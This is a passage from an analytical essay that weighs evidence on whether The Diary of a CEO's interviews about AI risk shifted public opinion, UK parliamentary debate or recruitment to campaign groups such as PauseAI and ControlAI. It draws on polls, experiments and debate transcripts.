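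The finding applies only partly to the AI episodes. The BBC could compare Seyfried's claims with decades of data on cancer survival, but no such data exist for superintelligence, and experts in the field disagree about it. The harm is also different in kind, since a patient who gives up chemotherapy may die, while someone who follows Hinton's advice to become a plumber risks a poor career choice.

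Bartlett's habit of letting factual claims pass carries over to his AI interviews. He pressed Hinton on whether new jobs would appear, and had raised general objections with other AI guests. But when Hinton said that cyberattacks had increased about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because of AI, Bartlett asked him to explain what a phishing attack was and did not ask where the figure came from, though it was a claim about the past that anyone could check.

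## Evidence of effects on opinion and politics

Millions of people played these episodes and others read about them, but that doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. An episode's causal effect is the difference between what people believe after it and what they would have believed without it. To measure it, a researcher could recruit a few thousand people, ask a randomly chosen half to watch Hinton's interview, and question everyone a month later. The researcher should compare everyone who was asked to watch, including those who didn't, with everyone who wasn't asked, because people willing to watch 90 minutes on AI probably differed from the rest to begin with.

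No known study of this kind covers The Diary of a CEO. Viewers' comments can't replace one, because someone who writes that an interview terrified them may have been frightened already, and people who were unmoved seldom comment. The existing evidence is indirect, and polls are the most obvious source.

### What polls measure

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run jointly by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. According to the Associated Press's report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as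 many wanted the government to protect workers.

Neither question was about extinction. A person might think AI is moving too fast because of data centres, chatbots or their own job. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night. The question about human control is closer to what Hinton and Yampolskiy discussed, but it measures what people want from the government, not how likely they think a loss of control is. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could still call preventing it extremely important.

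In a British parliamentary debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of people said that proper regulation would make them more comfortable with AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). People could agree with that for reasons unrelated to the podcast, such as a bad experience with a chatbot.

A single poll can't show a change in concern. Even a series of identical polls showing a clear rise after June 2025 wouldn't establish the cause, because more people were also using AI themselves and reading about layoffs. By the time of the AP-NORC poll, as Ortutay and Sanders noted, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown, and data centres had become an issue in major election races.

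The guests also spoke elsewhere. Hinton appeared on One Decision's podcast in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) five weeks after his interview with Bartlett, and on the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast in *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) that October. A commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* (x-risk means existential risk) listed other events that had drawn wide coverage: two open letters, Hinton's Nobel Prize, and an interview in which he raised his estimate of the danger from 10% to between 10 and 20%. Someone who became worried in the summer of 2025 could have heard Hinton's argument in several places and might not remember which came first.

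### How a poll could miss a real effect

A flat line in the polls would not show that the episodes had no effect either. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that 2 million of Britain's roughly 55 million adults watched one episode, that none of them had been worried about AI before, and that a tenth became worried because of it. That is 200,000 people, and the national figure would rise by:

200,000 ÷ 55,000,000 = 0.36 percentage points

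A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points, because each poll has its own error. Even if all 2 million viewers had become worried, the national figure would rise by only 3.6 points, which might not be detectable with two polls of that size. For a change a tenth as large, 0.36 points, to equal the margin of error, each poll would need around 145,000 respondents.

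Asking respondents whether they had seen the episode wouldn't solve the problem. On these assumptions, a poll of 1,000 people would include about 36 viewers, too few to support firm conclusions. Any difference between them and the other respondents might also have existed before they watched it.

But a change too small for polls to detect could still matter in politics. Two hundred thousand people spread evenly over Britain's 650 constituencies is about 300 in each. PauseAI UK, a campaign group that wants a global halt to the development of the most powerful AI, describes a hopeful scenario in *One year of PauseAI UK* that needs only 20 volunteers per constituency, all emailing their MP and attending meetings. Volunteering takes much more commitment than worrying about AI, but a campaign could still find that many volunteers through an audience effect this small.

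### Experiments with warnings about AI

Experiments avoid the problem of rival causes by randomly assigning what each participant sees. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm to society or a benefit, and then answered questions about their concerns.

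Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the common criticism that extinction warnings draw attention away from problems such as biased algorithms, at least for the public's stated concerns. It doesn't show whether the warnings distract politicians or journalists, who have limited time and space.

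The result applies more directly to press coverage of the podcast than to the podcast itself, because the participants read headlines. But nearly all the articles about Hinton's and Yampolskiy's interviews led with jobs, and a headline about plumbers, for example, may not have raised readers' concern about extinction.

Watching an interview could have a larger or smaller effect than reading an assigned headline. Hinton had time to explain why digital minds can share what they learn, which may persuade people whom a headline would not. Viewers also choose what to watch, and those who click on a warning about AI may be unusually open to it, or may already be so worried that their views have little room to change. Many viewers leave a long interview early, so how much of it they hear varies widely.

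Timing also affects survey results, because a question asked straight after a message partly measures what is fresh in someone's mind. AI Basics, an interactive video workshop, asks participants at the start and again at the end how important the AI revolution is. Its maker reports that the share who compare it to the evolution of humans, rather than to the internet or the Industrial Revolution, rises from about 10% to about 40%. There is no comparison group, participants know what the workshop is about, and any effect has had no time to fade. A similar survey of Bartlett's viewers would need to question them again weeks later, when they had gone back to thinking about other things.

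### What politicians credited

Politicians often name the people who helped them with a speech, so parliamentary debates are a useful place to look for influence. MPs and peers debated the dangers of AI three times between 10 December 2025 and 29 January 2026, around the time of Bartlett's episodes with Harris, Russell and Bengio. The opening speakers acknowledged help from other sources, although the timing might suggest a connection to the episodes.

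| Date | Opening speaker | What he asked for | Campaign group he thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Iqbal Mohamed, independent MP | An AI bill, prepared across parties | PauseAI |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Conservative peer | A ban on developing superintelligence in the UK, and an international agreement to prohibit it | ControlAI |
| 29 January 2026 | Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, Labour peer | An international moratorium on superintelligence | ControlAI |

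Most of the details suggest that the podcast was not the source of Mohamed's speech, although he quoted three of its guests, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, one after another in the Parallel Parliament transcript. Bengio's episode came out eight days after the debate. Mohamed quoted Hinton as putting the existential threat at more than 50%, but Hinton had told Bartlett's audience 10 to 20%. Russell's interview came out six days before the debate, so it could be the source of the Russell quotation, but Mohamed thanked two PauseAI organisers for helping him prepare and urged other MPs to read the group's briefing.

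The campaigners' own account fits this. *One year of PauseAI UK* says the group proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. The group was seeking donations at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate its role, but Mohamed's thanks support its main claim. Several of the speakers had also signed the group's open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025, before Bartlett released his interviews with Yampolskiy, Harris, Russell and Bengio.

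Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support in preparing his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He built his question around a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. He traced his interest in the subject, which long predates podcasts, to a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had first spoken about it in the House in his twenties. The peers who followed him cited an open letter, a newspaper interview, an engineering institution's briefing and remarks by Anthropic's executives.

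On 29 January, Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI and drew on that week's warning from Anthropic's chief executive and a report by the government's AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger ended with Hinton's remark that it was a good time to be 76. Hinton was 77 when he spoke to Bartlett, so the line probably came from an earlier interview. None of the first nine speakers in the Commons debate, the first eight on 8 January or the first five on 29 January named The Diary of a CEO.

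Politicians don't credit everything that influences them, and a peer who had watched Yampolskiy on YouTube might prefer to cite an official source such as MI5. Jim Shannon, a Democratic Unionist MP who told the Commons debate that he knew very little about AI, recalled "an article some time ago" saying that AI could do over 80% of jobs in 15 to 20 years. Yampolskiy's forecast is different, but Shannon's example shows how a claim about jobs can reach Parliament through the press without its author being named.

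Parliament was also discussing AI risk well before most of the episodes were released. UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) records a debate on 24 July 2023 about advanced AI, its risks and how to regulate it. Only Gawdat's first interview had been released by then.

### Yampolskiy's evidence to Parliament

A stronger candidate for political influence is Yampolskiy's appearance before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, on 17 December 2025, three and a half months after his interview with Bartlett came out. In the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the chair introduced him by his university post, cybersecurity laboratory, books and more than 300 scholarly works, and nobody linked the invitation to the podcast. Someone on the committee's staff may have discovered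 him there, but his academic record is enough to explain the invitation.

The session also let the committee weigh Yampolskiy's answers against another expert's, which Bartlett's audience could not do. Yampolskiy repeated much of what he had told Bartlett, including the comparison with video phones. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked how concerned he was about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten, he answered "Eleven". Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor who studies AI and work, gave evidence in the same session and put his own concern at four or five. Mollick was more sceptical about superintelligence and wanted quick responses to harms as they appear, while Yampolskiy wanted a ban on developing uncontrolled superintelligence.

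Swayne's question is a rare case in which a question in Parliament can be traced to an extinction warning. It came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against superintelligence, which Swayne had just received unsolicited in the post. He had never heard of Yudkowsky and had got as far as the introduction, but he read out the endorsement by the actor and writer Stephen Fry.

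A podcast could still help campaigners indirectly, by creating voters who care. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a member of the European Parliament who told PauseAI that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. If she meant it, a large audience matters even if no politician cites the show. But PauseAI was arguing for its own approach, and she may have been politely excusing inaction, so the anecdote is weak evidence that public support would make her act.

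### From watching to joining

Recruitment would be a more direct sign of influence than a speech, because Yampolskiy asked for it. PauseAI noted in a September 2025 newsletter that he had suggested on Bartlett's podcast that people who wanted to act should join organisations like PauseAI. The group then had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. Because the newsletter went out within days of the episode, these figures are close to a baseline from before any effect.

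PauseAI was so small that even a slight effect from the interview would have been noticeable in its membership. If one in every 10,000 of the interview's 24 million views had led someone to join, PauseAI would have gained 2,400 members and grown to five times its size. But the newsletter gave no count of recruits who named the show. One maker of AI safety videos has written that an interview with Yampolskiy led many people to sign up for PauseAI, but did not give a number. Yampolskiy has also given interviews to other hosts, so that interview may not have been the one on The Diary of a CEO.

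Protest numbers did rise. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's largest protest as of about a year before the post had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London. Half came from a separate group concerned with AI's existing harms, which leaves about 150 for PauseAI. Over that year PauseAI UK also hired a deputy director, ran two conferences and got its open letter into Time magazine. It expects future growth to come mainly from AI progress itself, because it thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry, and every improvement in AI takes more people past that point.

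PauseAI UK also thinks that worry about jobs or autonomous weapons can lead to worry about extinction, because those dangers are easier to picture. If so, the newspapers that reduced Yampolskiy's interview to a forecast about work may still have helped his larger cause. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a reader could just as plausibly worry about unemployment and want a tax on AI companies without ever thinking about extinction.

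People who fund AI safety videos disagree about whether long interviews are especially good at getting people to act. Abramovitch, whose method counts minutes watched, thinks they are. He asked a critic when a video of a minute or less had ever made the critic do anything, compared with a 100-minute podcast or a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read. His view has some support, since many people who work in AI safety say that Robert Miles's videos first drew them in, and few would say the same of a short clip.

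His critics answer that the hundredth minute of viewing probably has much less effect than the first, and that time spent watching is not action. Their best example is the video *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists among ControlAI's collaborations with YouTube creators. The trick was to email a politician using ControlAI's online tool. The video had led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Another ControlAI collaboration had 1.4 million views but reportedly produced far fewer emails.

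View counts and hours watched are poor guides to political effect, because a clear request to a modest audience can produce more emails than a frightening conversation with a huge one. At the first video's rate, Yampolskiy's interview would have generated 600,000 emails. That is far too high to be a realistic estimate, since the short video was made to get people to send an email, and a small channel's viewers may be unusually committed.

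ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, while one sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Yet Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI, so the group had evidently found a way to reach peers without a large following of its own.

Slower effects are harder to rule out. Someone who watches the Hinton episode in June may join a campaign group the following spring, after losing a job or reading a book, and a count of emails in the first week would miss them. Groups could learn a good deal with little effort by asking each new member where they first heard about AI risk and what made them join, since the two answers may well differ.
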